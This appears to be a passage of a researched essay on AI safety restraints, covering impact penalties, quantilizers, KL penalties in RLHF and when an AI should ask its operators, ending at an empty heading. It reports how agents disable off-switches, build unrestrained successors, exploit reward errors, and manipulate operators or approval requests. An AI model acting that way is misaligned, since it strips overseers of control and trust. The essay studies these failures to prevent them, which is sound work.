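Later researchers looked for measures simple enough to test on a computer. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured an agent's impact by the situations, or states, that it could no longer bring about afterwards. Let $R(x;y)$ be how easily the agent can reach state *y* from state *x*, from 0 for impossible to 1. The penalty for being in state *s* when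 the baseline is $s'$ is the average loss over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y} \max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\big)$$

They illustrate this with two vases. A robot stands in the middle of a row of three squares, with a vase on either side. At each step it can break one of the vases or do nothing. There are four states: both vases intact, only the left one, only the right one, or neither. At first, the robot can reach all four. After breaking the left vase, it can reach only two, so it has lost two of the four and the penalty is 1/2. After breaking both, it can reach only the last state, so the penalty is 3/4.

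A penalty based only on whether the robot can return to its starting state would reach its maximum when the first vase breaks, leaving the robot no reason to spare the second. Relative reachability does better, but it has a similar weakness when there are many vases. However many separate vases there are, the penalty for breaking *k* of them is $1 - 2^{-k}$, because each break halves the number of reachable states. The penalty for breaking ten vases is about 0.999, and breaking ninety more adds less than 0.001.

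Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which looks at how well the agent could pursue various other goals. The designers choose these goals, called auxiliary goals, and can even generate them at random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total score available on goal *i* if the agent takes action *a* now and afterwards does its best at that goal. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

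$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals. "Keep left" gives a point after every step at which the left vase is intact, and "smash all" gives a point after every step at which both vases are broken. Each step of delay multiplies a point's value by 0.9, so a point at every step from now on is worth 10 in total.

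| Action now | Available on "keep left" | Available on "smash all" | Total change | Change ÷ 18.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Break left vase | 0 | 9 | 10.9 | 0.60 |
| Break right vase | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the default in the experiments of Turner and colleagues, the penalty is 0.40 for breaking the left vase and 0.03 for breaking the right one. If a shortcut through a vase added 0.1 to the robot's reward, the robot would break the right vase but not the left. Relative reachability penalizes both breakages equally, but here the penalty for the right vase is smaller because neither auxiliary goal depends on keeping it.

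The table also shows that the agent is penalized for gains in ability. Breaking a vase makes it easier to smash everything, and this gain counts just as a loss would. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage the agent from resisting shutdown. An agent about to be switched off can achieve almost nothing, so resisting would increase its abilities, and a penalty for losses alone would not apply.

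### What should the agent's results be compared with?

Krakovna and colleagues tested these measures in small grid worlds, scaling the results so that 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it usually reached its goal without touching the dish. Agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state. They took the sushi off the belt because the person eating it would have been an irreversible change.

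In another world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.98. The baseline was now the world in which the agent had never acted, where the vase breaks. Most versions of the penalty made the agent rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, so here too the penalty caused the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

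The remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step, called the stepwise inaction baseline. Once the vase is off the belt, leaving it there adds no further penalty, so the agent has no reason to put it back. With this baseline, both measures did well in the sushi and vase environments. They also did well in a third environment, where the shortest route leaves a box permanently stuck in a corner and an agent without a penalty scored 0.

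Comparing one step at a time can miss delayed effects, so the comparison has to look several steps ahead. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it immediately makes a difference of only 1 point. If the comparison instead assumes that the agent does nothing after this step, the difference is the whole value of staying on, 250 points at the discount rate in their experiments.

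They tested this version against others in five worlds. The relative reachability agent here used the baseline in which the agent had never acted.

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
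| Returning a rescued vase to the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalized gains. Their own agent had a perfect model of its tiny world, and a version that learned without one disabled the off-switch. Surprisingly, in the crate world, five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to keep the agent from getting the crate stuck, although none of them was about crates in corners. This is probably because a stuck crate makes many different goals harder to achieve.

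Krakovna and colleagues still had to set the weight of each penalty. In each world, they tried eight values and kept the one that produced the best behaviour by the designers' own standards, which the agent never saw. The people tuning the agents therefore had to recognize a bad side effect, even though the agents needed no description of one.

### SafeLife

In these small worlds, each level has a single side effect to avoid. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a more demanding test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. The agent moves around the grid, building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Green patterns, which don't affect its reward, often lie near where it works, and a reckless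 agent tends to destroy them.

The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. Because some levels produce new cells at random, Wainwright and Eckersley average over 1,000 successive states both with and without the agent. They count it as cheating to train an agent on this score or to tell it that green cells are special. Agents trained only to earn rewards did the tasks well but caused large side effects.

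Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation on SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high, though the number had no obvious meaning. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal, and usually 3.9 million more learning its real task with the penalty. The table compares it with an agent trained by the same basic method without a penalty.

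| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Slightly higher | 28% as large |
| Remove red patterns | About equal | About 75% as large |
| Build patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% as large |
| Build patterns, new cells appearing at random | 111% as large | 39% as large |

With a simpler penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, the agent protected the green cells better in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the last task it usually earned none, because it wandered erratically.

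These are good results for a method that had no information about green cells, but they are uneven. The researchers tested the agents on their training levels, eight at a time, and the results depended on which levels were used. In another batch of experiments on the first task, side effects were just over half as large as without the penalty, rather than 28%. A much heavier penalty made the agent stop moving entirely. Using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one or two gave worse results, which surprised Turner and colleagues because more goals had helped in the small worlds.

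None of these agents was a language model. For an AI agent that works on a computer, doing nothing may simply mean running no command, but someone would still have to estimate how each command changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Even the best SafeLife result left more than a quarter of the damage, which is far too much if one of the side effects could be catastrophic.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

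The stepwise baseline assumes that doing nothing is safe. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that if doing nothing would crash the car, the AI gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it. Designers could use a safer default, such as following the road, but they would need to know what is safe for each kind of task.

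Some offsetting is also desirable. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise penalty counts the broken vase against the robot when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an AI should undo changes that were only a means to its task, such as the open door, but leave alone those that result from completing it, such as the rescued vase. The AI would need a model of what causes what, and they don't know how to extend the approach to tasks without a clear finishing point.

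Their strongest example concerns a chemical plant. An AI is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste, and another produces a larger amount of harmless waste, such as oxygen. The AI chooses the toxic reaction because it releases less waste, and a heavier penalty would only shut the plant down. The AI could tell the two kinds of waste apart if its measure of impact included goals that toxic waste would obstruct, but the designers would have to know what is worth protecting to choose those goals.

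Tuning the weight can't make up for a poor measure. Armstrong and Levinstein describe starting with a very large weight, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI does something useful. Suppose a safe plan has a task score of 0.9 and a distance of 10, while a dangerous one has a score of 1 and a distance of 10.5. The AI does nothing until the weight falls below about 0.095, and then it chooses the dangerous plan, so no weight makes it choose the safe one. If the measure gave the dangerous plan a distance of 1,000, a wide range of weights would make the AI choose the safe plan.

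An AI might also get round measures that depend on its own abilities. Naiff and Goel report Armstrong's further argument that such an AI could build a second AI and let it act freely. The first AI's abilities might hardly change while the second became very powerful. This wouldn't get round a penalty for losses alone, but that penalty doesn't stop the AI from gaining power. A powerful enough AI could do enormous damage while keeping all its own options open. Measurements of the world, like the air pressure in Dhaka, don't depend on which machine caused the change.

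### Could an AI learn which changes people would mind?

Christiano doubted that anyone could define low impact well. He proposed that an AI learn to predict which changes people would call problematic if asked, and avoid those. If it predicted badly, it would be unsure about many changes and could treat them all with caution.

He also argued that this approach should do at least as well as a separate measure of impact. Suppose the AI can learn which changes are big but not which are important, and 1% of big changes are important. It can then assign every big change at least a 1% chance of being a problem. If that is enough to make it avoid or flag the change, it behaves like a low-impact AI even though no one has defined impact. Learning also had a better record than writing definitions by hand, and it would fit more easily into existing systems.

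Yudkowsky replied that people can check only so much. He imagined ten checkers who can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, for a total of 440. If the AI detects a catastrophic change but ranks it 1,000th on its list of possible problems, nobody will check it. He expected many false alarms, because a limited AI would lack the knowledge to tell them from real disasters.

He was more worried that the AI would learn something that matched people's judgments on every example but failed once the AI had new options, especially since its search would favour plans that the predictor misjudged. If low impact has a simple core that people understand, they can work out in advance how it will apply to new options. Christiano was also considering the change from a weak AI with simple plans to a smarter one with cleverer plans, but he thought a handwritten definition was even less likely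 than a learned one to keep working after that change.

Naiff and Goel give some reasons to think that impact is easier to learn than values. People with different values can still agree on how big a change is, as Gandhi and Hitler would have about the invasion of Poland. Where people disagree about size, an AI could treat a change as large if anyone considers it large. Overestimating an impact is also a less serious mistake than underestimating it, since it only makes the AI less useful.

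Naiff and Goel suggest training a language model on people's ratings of impact after it has learned about the world from text. A separate classifier could store what the model learns from the ratings, so that later changes to its picture of the world wouldn't affect them. This is close to what Christiano wanted, and language models' skill at predicting human judgments should make it more practical. But Naiff and Goel warn that the model may learn to manipulate the check and exploit its mistakes.

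## Can an AI be built to stop when the task is done well enough?

An AI with an impact penalty still searches for the plan with the best total score, even when its impact is already tiny. Suppose it has found an ordinary way to paint a car pink with a penalty of 0.01, which its operators would accept. If editing the neighbours' memories would lower the measured penalty to 0.009, the AI will edit their memories. Arbital's *Mild optimization* warns that this continued optimization tends to break any measure of impact with even a subtle flaw. A mildly optimizing AI would get the impact fairly low, paint the car and stop.

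Mildness can't replace the other restraints, because a plan that takes little effort may still have enormous effects. The hope is that an AI with a small task, a penalty on impact and no drive to do the task perfectly or minimize its impact completely would be much less likely to exploit its designers' mistakes.

### Why a satisficer might build a maximizer

Mickey's broom kept fetching water to make it ever more likely that the cauldron was full. A satisficing AI has no such incentive, because it accepts any plan that meets a fixed standard. If Mickey had told the broom to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, it could have stopped after a normal number of buckets.

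But the rule doesn't make the AI stop. A plan that floods the workshop to reach a 99.999999% chance of success also satisfies the rule. So does building a maximizer, an AI that always pursues the highest possible score, and leaving the job to it. This worry dates back to at least 2011, when Armstrong wrote *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, which is listed in *Mild Optimization*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject.

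A satisficing AI that can rewrite itself might not need to build another machine to do the optimizing. Where its program picks a random plan from those that are good enough, it could pick the best one about as easily. Arbital calls this a lack of reflective stability, meaning that the satisficing rule lets the AI stay a satisficer but equally lets it become something else. A stable rule would have to count optimizing done by any machine the AI builds as the AI's own.

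### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a different kind of limit in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives every possible action a probability. These might be the probabilities that a trusted person would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and draws one of those at random in proportion to its base probability. If $\gamma(a)$ is the base probability of action *a*, then apart from an action that straddles the cut-off,

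$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With *q* = 1 it simply imitates the base distribution, and as *q* shrinks towards 0 it becomes a maximizer.

No action ever becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base. So if $c(a)$ is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

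The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times its value under the base distribution. The designers don't have to tell the AI what *c* is, or know it themselves. The gentlest setting of the Outcome Pump had a guarantee of the same form.

Suppose a trusted person is equally likely to choose any of a million plans, one of which is catastrophic. In the worst case, the catastrophic plan has the highest score, so a maximizer always chooses it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks at random from the 10,000 highest-scoring plans, so it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the catastrophic one. That is a hundred times riskier than the person but much safer than the maximizer. If the catastrophic plan scores below the top 1%, the quantilizer never chooses it.

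No other method can guarantee less expected harm than a quantilizer and still score as high. If a method made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and all the harm came from that action, the expected harm would exceed the quantilizer's guarantee. A method that stays within the $1/q$ limit scores highest by putting as much probability as it can on the top actions, which is what a quantilizer does.

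The limit also covers delegation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) points out that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. If one human plan in 10 million involves building an unrestrained optimizer, the 0.01-quantilizer builds one at most once in 100,000 tries. The one-in-10-million figure is invented, and it would be much higher if the trusted people worked at an AI laboratory.

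For moderate values of *q*, something close to a quantilizer is easy to build. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing *N* actions from the base and taking the best. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, so this method makes it at most *N* times as likely as it was under the base. Taking the best of 100 therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. But matching a *q* of one in a billion would mean drawing and scoring about a billion plans. Training an AI directly to behave like a quantilizer is harder, and a comment replying to another on a newsletter from Forethought, a research group, calls it an open problem.

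### How much optimization is worth the risk?

Taylor later described the score as an estimate of what people really want that is accurate on average across the base distribution. In *Another view of quantilizers*, she showed that a quantilizer is the best response if the estimate might be wrong in the most damaging way. She also showed that the AI should do nothing if even a quantilizer can't guarantee a result above zero.

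An example shows how this limits *q*. Suppose human plans have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and do an average of 0.01 points of harm that the scores leave out.

| Fraction *q* | Average score | Most hidden harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 | −0.005 |

Going from the top 10% to the top 1% gains 0.045 points and risks another 0.9. The designers therefore need to estimate roughly how much hidden harm to expect from the base distribution, which is hard if the harm consists of very rare disasters.

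The guarantee also treats everything the score leaves out as a possible harm. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) considers what happens if ordinary actions also have large hidden benefits. Someone's choice of breakfast might eventually lead to something wonderful or terrible, and on average the two cancel out. A quantilizer might keep the terrible results and lose the wonderful ones. The bound would still hold, but it would allow up to $1/q$ times the harm from ordinary actions, which is already enormous. Carey concludes that only exact imitation is safe if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad. He thinks some useful tasks might meet Taylor's assumption, but that finding out would take experiments.

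### Many small choices

The bound covers a single draw. If an AI makes many choices and quantilizes each one separately, the multipliers can compound. Suppose it plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that many points, and the base distribution picks numbers uniformly at random. If it quantilizes each game separately with *q* = 0.125, it names a number above 0.875 in both and earns 1.875 points on average, but each pair it can name is 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. If it quantilizes over pairs instead, the multiplier stays at 8, and it earns about 1.67 points on average.

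This matters when harm comes from a combination of choices. In one extreme example, an AI buys or sells a single share every minute, and the base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. A trader could write the code for a dangerous AI this way without making any trade more than twice as likely as the coin toss would. A limit on each step therefore doesn't limit the whole sequence, although separately quantilized choices would be very unlikely to produce such a program.

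*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to long series of decisions and gives a reasonably fast algorithm for it, but assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the others. This assumption excludes cases like the stock trader. If the AI chose one complete plan for the year, the original bound would hold again, but the AI would get only one selection from the top 1% instead of thousands.

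### Bad bases and superhuman tasks

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. If the base is uniform, so that all outcomes are equally likely, dangerous ones are no longer rare. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves, roughly, that when one set of outcomes contains several copies of another, a quantilizer with a uniform base favours the larger set under most goals. An agent that has power and stays switched on usually has more outcomes open to it, so the theorem suggests that such a quantilizer would tend to keep its power and stay switched on.

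A base drawn from human behaviour avoids this but limits what the AI can do, because the cap on catastrophes also applies to successes. Let *s* be the chance that the base distribution completes the task and *k* the chance that it causes a catastrophe. To succeed at least half the time, the quantilizer needs a *q* of at most 2*s*, and setting *q* to 2*s* gives a bound on catastrophe of $k/(2s)$. If *k* is one in a million, the bound is 1 in 20,000 for a task that people complete once in a hundred tries. For a cancer cure that they would find once in a billion tries, the bound is 500, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. So the guarantee is useful only for tasks at which people are much more likely to succeed than to cause a catastrophe, and many pivotal acts would not meet that condition.

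### The KL penalty

Companies that train language models already limit optimization in a somewhat similar way. When they train a model to earn high ratings from another that imitates people's judgments, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they also penalize it for moving away from its starting model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

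$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the new model's answers and $\pi_0$ those of the starting model. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If training maximizes the average reward *U* minus $\beta$ times this distance, the ideal result, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, is the starting model with each answer reweighted by its reward:

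$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{U(x)/\beta}$$

A quantilizer puts a fixed limit on how much more likely any answer can become. The KL penalty limits only an average, so one answer can become vastly more likely if the others hardly change. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its base, and it causes the one-in-a-million catastrophe at most once in 10,000 tries. Another AI with the same divergence could cause it about 38% of the time. Even with a divergence of 0.1 nats, an AI could cause it once in a hundred tries.

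### When are the errors too large?

Whether an optimizer exploits this freedom depends on how common extreme errors in the reward are. In *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They proved that whether the adage holds depends critically on how often the measure and the true goal differ by a huge amount. If such gaps are common enough, optimizing the measure can lead to worse results on the true goal.

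Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) applied this question to the KL penalty in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They modeled the reward as an answer's true value plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows, as with wealth or earthquake sizes. They proved that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some other model earns an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance from the starting model.

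When rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average reward while staying close to the starting model by giving a gigantic reward a tiny probability. Suppose it gets a reward of about a million once in 100,000 answers, which adds about 10 to its average. If the starting model's chance of exceeding *t* is $1/t^3$, the KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.0003 nats. If the chance is $e^{-t}$, which isn't heavy-tailed, the divergence is about 10 nats, and getting the same increase from larger but rarer rewards wouldn't reduce it. When the gigantic rewards come from errors, the average true value can stay where it was before training.

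"Catastrophic" in the title means that all this optimization achieves nothing, and the proof doesn't show that it causes a disaster. Under suitable conditions, optimization also achieves nothing when an AI picks at random from all answers that score above a very high threshold. A quantilizer with a tiny *q* behaves this way, so quantilizing doesn't make a badly wrong reward useful, though it still limits the harm.

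Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors aren't heavy-tailed and are independent of the true value, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper limit. They then tested two small open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chatbot. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one model's ratings of random text were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-scoring one for 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

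These results would suggest that RLHF is in little danger from over-optimization, but earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true performance falls when training goes too far. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors aren't independent of true value, since whatever makes the reward model score an answer too highly may also make the answer worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

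### Close to the model, far from the person

Even a perfect limit on distance from the starting model wouldn't limit distance from the people the model imitates. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the model can't rule it out and assigns it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An AI that takes the action once in 1,000 tries is at zero distance from the model but infinitely far from the person. A quantilizer that used the model as its base would have the same fault.

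The silent teacher is a real case of this. Cohen and colleagues let it move up to 10 nats from the starting model in some runs and 20 in others. Ten nats is enough for it to adopt behaviour that the starting model shows in about one conversation in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just said, "I didn't want to bother you." When they made the conversations longer without raising the limit, the share of empty replies stayed about the same under the lower limit and rose under the higher one. A small average distance per word can therefore accompany a large change in behaviour.

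Their theorem explains why the penalty for switching to silence can be small. As in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof, past data can't count against an altered model that matches the original until after an event *E* that has never happened. Here, the altered model predicts that the person will start pursuing reward once *E* happens, and an ideal imitator that prefers short programs must give that model some weight. If the alteration takes 100 bits (an invented figure), switching to reward-seeking adds at most about 69 nats to the penalty, however long the AI then runs. More training data helps very little because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found.

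The proof concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the full failure. They propose using the cautious imitator as the starting model. With high probability, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the person would, so an AI that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to the person. The imitator's requests for help become rare over time. Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 agent also defers to a mentor but needs no KL limit. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance" at best, because an AI that must avoid radically inhuman behaviour can't use every method that a superhuman intelligence might find.

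## What should an AI ask its operators, and when?

Under several of the restraints described so far, the AI refers doubtful cases to a person. For example, a conservative AI can flag an unusual step, and a low-impact AI can flag a large change.

An AI that queries its operator has to notice an ambiguity, decide whether it matters, put the question in terms the operator understands, and change its plan to fit the answer. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of AI agents that use apps on someone's behalf, gives an easy example. A user wants to return "the shirt I bought last week", but the agent finds several recent shirts, so it lists them and asks which one. The case is easy because the order history makes the ambiguity obvious and the user can tell the shirts apart.

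### Tanks or sunshine?

Ambiguities are much harder to notice when an AI learns its task from examples. Yudkowsky notes in *Task identification problem* that, with some designs, examples might be the only way people can communicate a task.

Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* uses an old machine-learning story that it calls a fable. Researchers train a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest, but they took all the photos with tanks on sunny days and all those without tanks on cloudy days. The network learns to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

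If an AI has mistakenly learned to identify tanks by a picture's brightness, asking its operator about borderline cases, a standard technique, would only make the problem worse. The AI would show the operator grids of random dots at medium brightness, and the operator, without knowing why the AI was asking, would say that none of them was a tank. The AI would conclude that only very bright pictures contain tanks. The operator's answers would all be correct, but the AI would use them to refine its brightness rule instead of learning what a tank looks like.

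The AI needs to notice that more than one simple rule fits the photos. Arbital suggests generating random images that fit the rule it has learned and checking whether a second program can tell them from the real photos. If the rule is only about brightness, the images will be bright static, which looks nothing like a tank among trees, so the rule must be leaving something out. Arbital also suggests blocking the first rule and making the AI learn again. If it finds a different rule that also fits, it can ask its operators about a picture on which the two disagree, such as a tank under a grey sky.

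A commenter thought a fairly sophisticated AI could already predict what people would say about such pictures, so the hard part was motivating it to ask. The reply was that an AI still learning what a "user" is can't rely on having already solved this problem.

Language models have learned what tanks are before anyone gives them a task, which helps. Designers can ask a model to point out ambiguous terms, or collect several of its answers and check whether they differ. Erdelt and a co-author compared these methods on 300 database tasks and found that they overlap somewhat but complement each other. Neither is likely to work when the model makes the same wrong assumption every time and doesn't detect it.

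### Which questions are worth asking?

An AI that is good at finding ambiguities may find far too many. It might spend a week asking about the wind and another asking about the height of the ground, and its programmers might lose interest before it asks the more important question of whether people need brains.

A simple rule is to ask when

$$p \times L > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the AI's best guess is wrong, *L* is the loss if it acts on that guess, and *c* is the cost of the operator's time. This assumes that the answer would be correct and would change the plan. If the AI is 90% sure that toy cars don't count and a mistake would cost 5 points, asking is worth 0.5 points. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the paint is deadly and the loss would be 10 million points, asking is worth 10.

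*L* is hard to estimate because it depends on the operator's values, which are what the AI is asking about. An AI that doesn't know people don't want to be poisoned will set *L* to zero and never ask about the paint.

Arbital suggests that the AI check all big impacts with its operators. It could list the changes its plan would make, largest first, and let people decide which are acceptable. A false alarm would take a little of someone's time, whereas the same mistake under an impact penalty might rule out a good plan.

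Yudkowsky's ten checkers, however, have time for only 440 checks a day, 40 of them detailed, so they would not reach a catastrophe ranked 1,000th on the first day. They would reach it on the third day if the plan could wait and no new questions arrived, so this limit matters most when an AI works quickly.

Ranking changes by size also helps only if disasters tend to be among the largest by the chosen measure. Ranking by displaced mass, for example, would put the release of a deadly virus near the bottom. If the ranking were unrelated to danger, the checkers would have a 4.4% chance of finding a particular catastrophe in a list of 10,000 changes.

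### How much should the AI work out for itself?

The better an AI understands its operators, the less it needs to ask them. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* describes six levels of understanding. In the names of these levels, "I" is the operator and "you" is the AI.

| Level | Response to an order to cure a patient's cancer | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| No understanding | Proposes plans that would kill the patient, so operators must check every effect | The operators overlook one |
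| Do What You Don't Know I Dislike | Seals off cut blood vessels, because it knows health matters to people | The operators stop checking things it seems to know |
| Do What You Know I Understood | Warns operators who expect a pill that it plans to operate | Knowing what people believe makes it easier to deceive them |
| Do What I Know I Mean | Works out from people's writing that they want the patient to be healthier | A complicated model of their wishes is harder to train and more likely to break |
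| Do What I Don't Know I Mean | Warns that an unfamiliar fact might change the operators' minds | The information itself might harm or mislead them |
| Extrapolated volition | Does what the operators would ask for if they were as intelligent as the AI | They can't easily check what their cleverer selves would want |

Each level removes some questions. At the second, the operators don't have to mention bleeding. At the third, they hear about differences between their expectations and the AI's without having to search for them. At the fourth, they don't have to explain what the cure is for. At the fifth, the AI can raise points they wouldn't have known to ask about, and at the last it might not ask anything.

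Arbital attributes most of these dangers to the higher levels in general. It adds that a very detailed model of a person might be a mind with its own interests. The risk may be lower if the AI uses its deeper understanding only to flag problems in plans that a simpler process has produced.

Christiano thought an AI could replace most of its questions with predictions of the answers. Yudkowsky (2015) agreed that this could work if the predictions were accurate enough, but warned that a reasonable prediction can still be disastrously wrong. For example, if a person looks into nine barrels and says "red" each time, an AI that can't see inside will predict "red" for the tenth, even if it is full of white balls. Small errors can also add up. If a person would raise a vital objection in one round out of 100, an AI that always predicts the most likely response will predict silence every time, so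 it will be right in 99 rounds but the objection will never come up.

Good predictions also make operators less careful. Arbital describes a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", in which the genie is right so often that people stop expecting the rare terrible mistake. They might skip their checks when the AI is right 99% of the time, although skipping them would be safe only at something like 99.999999%. Over 1,000 tasks, an AI that is right 99% of the time fails 10 times on average, compared with 0.00001 times at the higher rate.

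The operators couldn't easily tell these two AIs apart by using them. An AI that is 99% reliable has about a 60% chance of completing its first 50 tasks without a failure. The operators would need to see about 300 million tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an AI had reached the higher figure.

Asking too often may also make people careless. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) examines harnesses, the software that gives a language model its tools and controls what it can do with them. It reports, from a single observation, that harmless approval requests pushed people towards settings that let the agent do more without asking. Experiments are needed to find out how carefully people check such requests in general.

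### When the AI has a stake in the answer

An AI that takes instructions will by default expect to do better if the instructions are easier, as Yudkowsky points out in *User manipulation*. Arbital's *User maximization* traces this to the way designers write the goal. Suppose the AI chooses a policy $\pi$ to maximize its chance of carrying out its instructions:

$$\max_{\pi}\; P(\text{the AI carries out } I(\pi) \mid \pi)$$

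Here $I(\pi)$ is the instructions people end up giving if the AI follows policy $\pi$. The AI can raise its score by changing those instructions. If it has a 90% chance of painting every car pink and a 99.9% chance of painting one, it gains by persuading its operators to want only one. Designers can remove this particular incentive by fixing the instructions before the AI plans, which makes them a constant in the formula.

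Scoring an AI on approval creates a similar incentive. Suppose people approve 60% of plans when the drawbacks come first and 80% when they come on the last page. Training that rewards approval will then favour putting them there. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) says, informally, that an incentive exists for any behaviour that increases the reward in training, so the AI needn't intend to mislead anyone. The AI can also score well by preventing disapproval, as when the falling beam kept the Outcome Pump's user from pressing the Regret Button.

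Keeping the instructions fixed is harder when the AI asks questions during the task, because the answers are new instructions. One possible solution is for the AI to treat each answer as evidence about something already settled, such as whether the operators meant to include toy cars when they gave the order. A coaxed answer would be no evidence of what they meant, so the AI would have no reason to coax one. But the designers would first have to give the AI the goal of doing what the operators meant.

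Arbital's strawberry example shows why that is difficult. One person holds objects up to a webcam, and another presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The AI might learn to provide strawberries, or it might learn to do whatever gets the button pressed, since both goals fit the examples. Arbital proposes making the learned goal depend on a direct relation between the object and the button that leaves out the person pressing it. Arbital also calls for an AI that can explain how it might paint cars pink without planning the explanation as a way to persuade its programmers to do it. Both are listed as open problems.

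A behaviorist genie would avoid some of this danger, but it could hardly get past the second level of the hierarchy, because the third requires a model of what people believe. To spare its operators the most questions, an AI would therefore need the same knowledge it would need to manipulate them.

Today's agents often write their own requests for approval, so a dangerous command can come with a reassuring explanation. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends that the harness show its own warning first and never approve a request automatically. The warning gives the operator some information the agent didn't write, but the operator still has to be able to judge the command.

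### Stopping halfway

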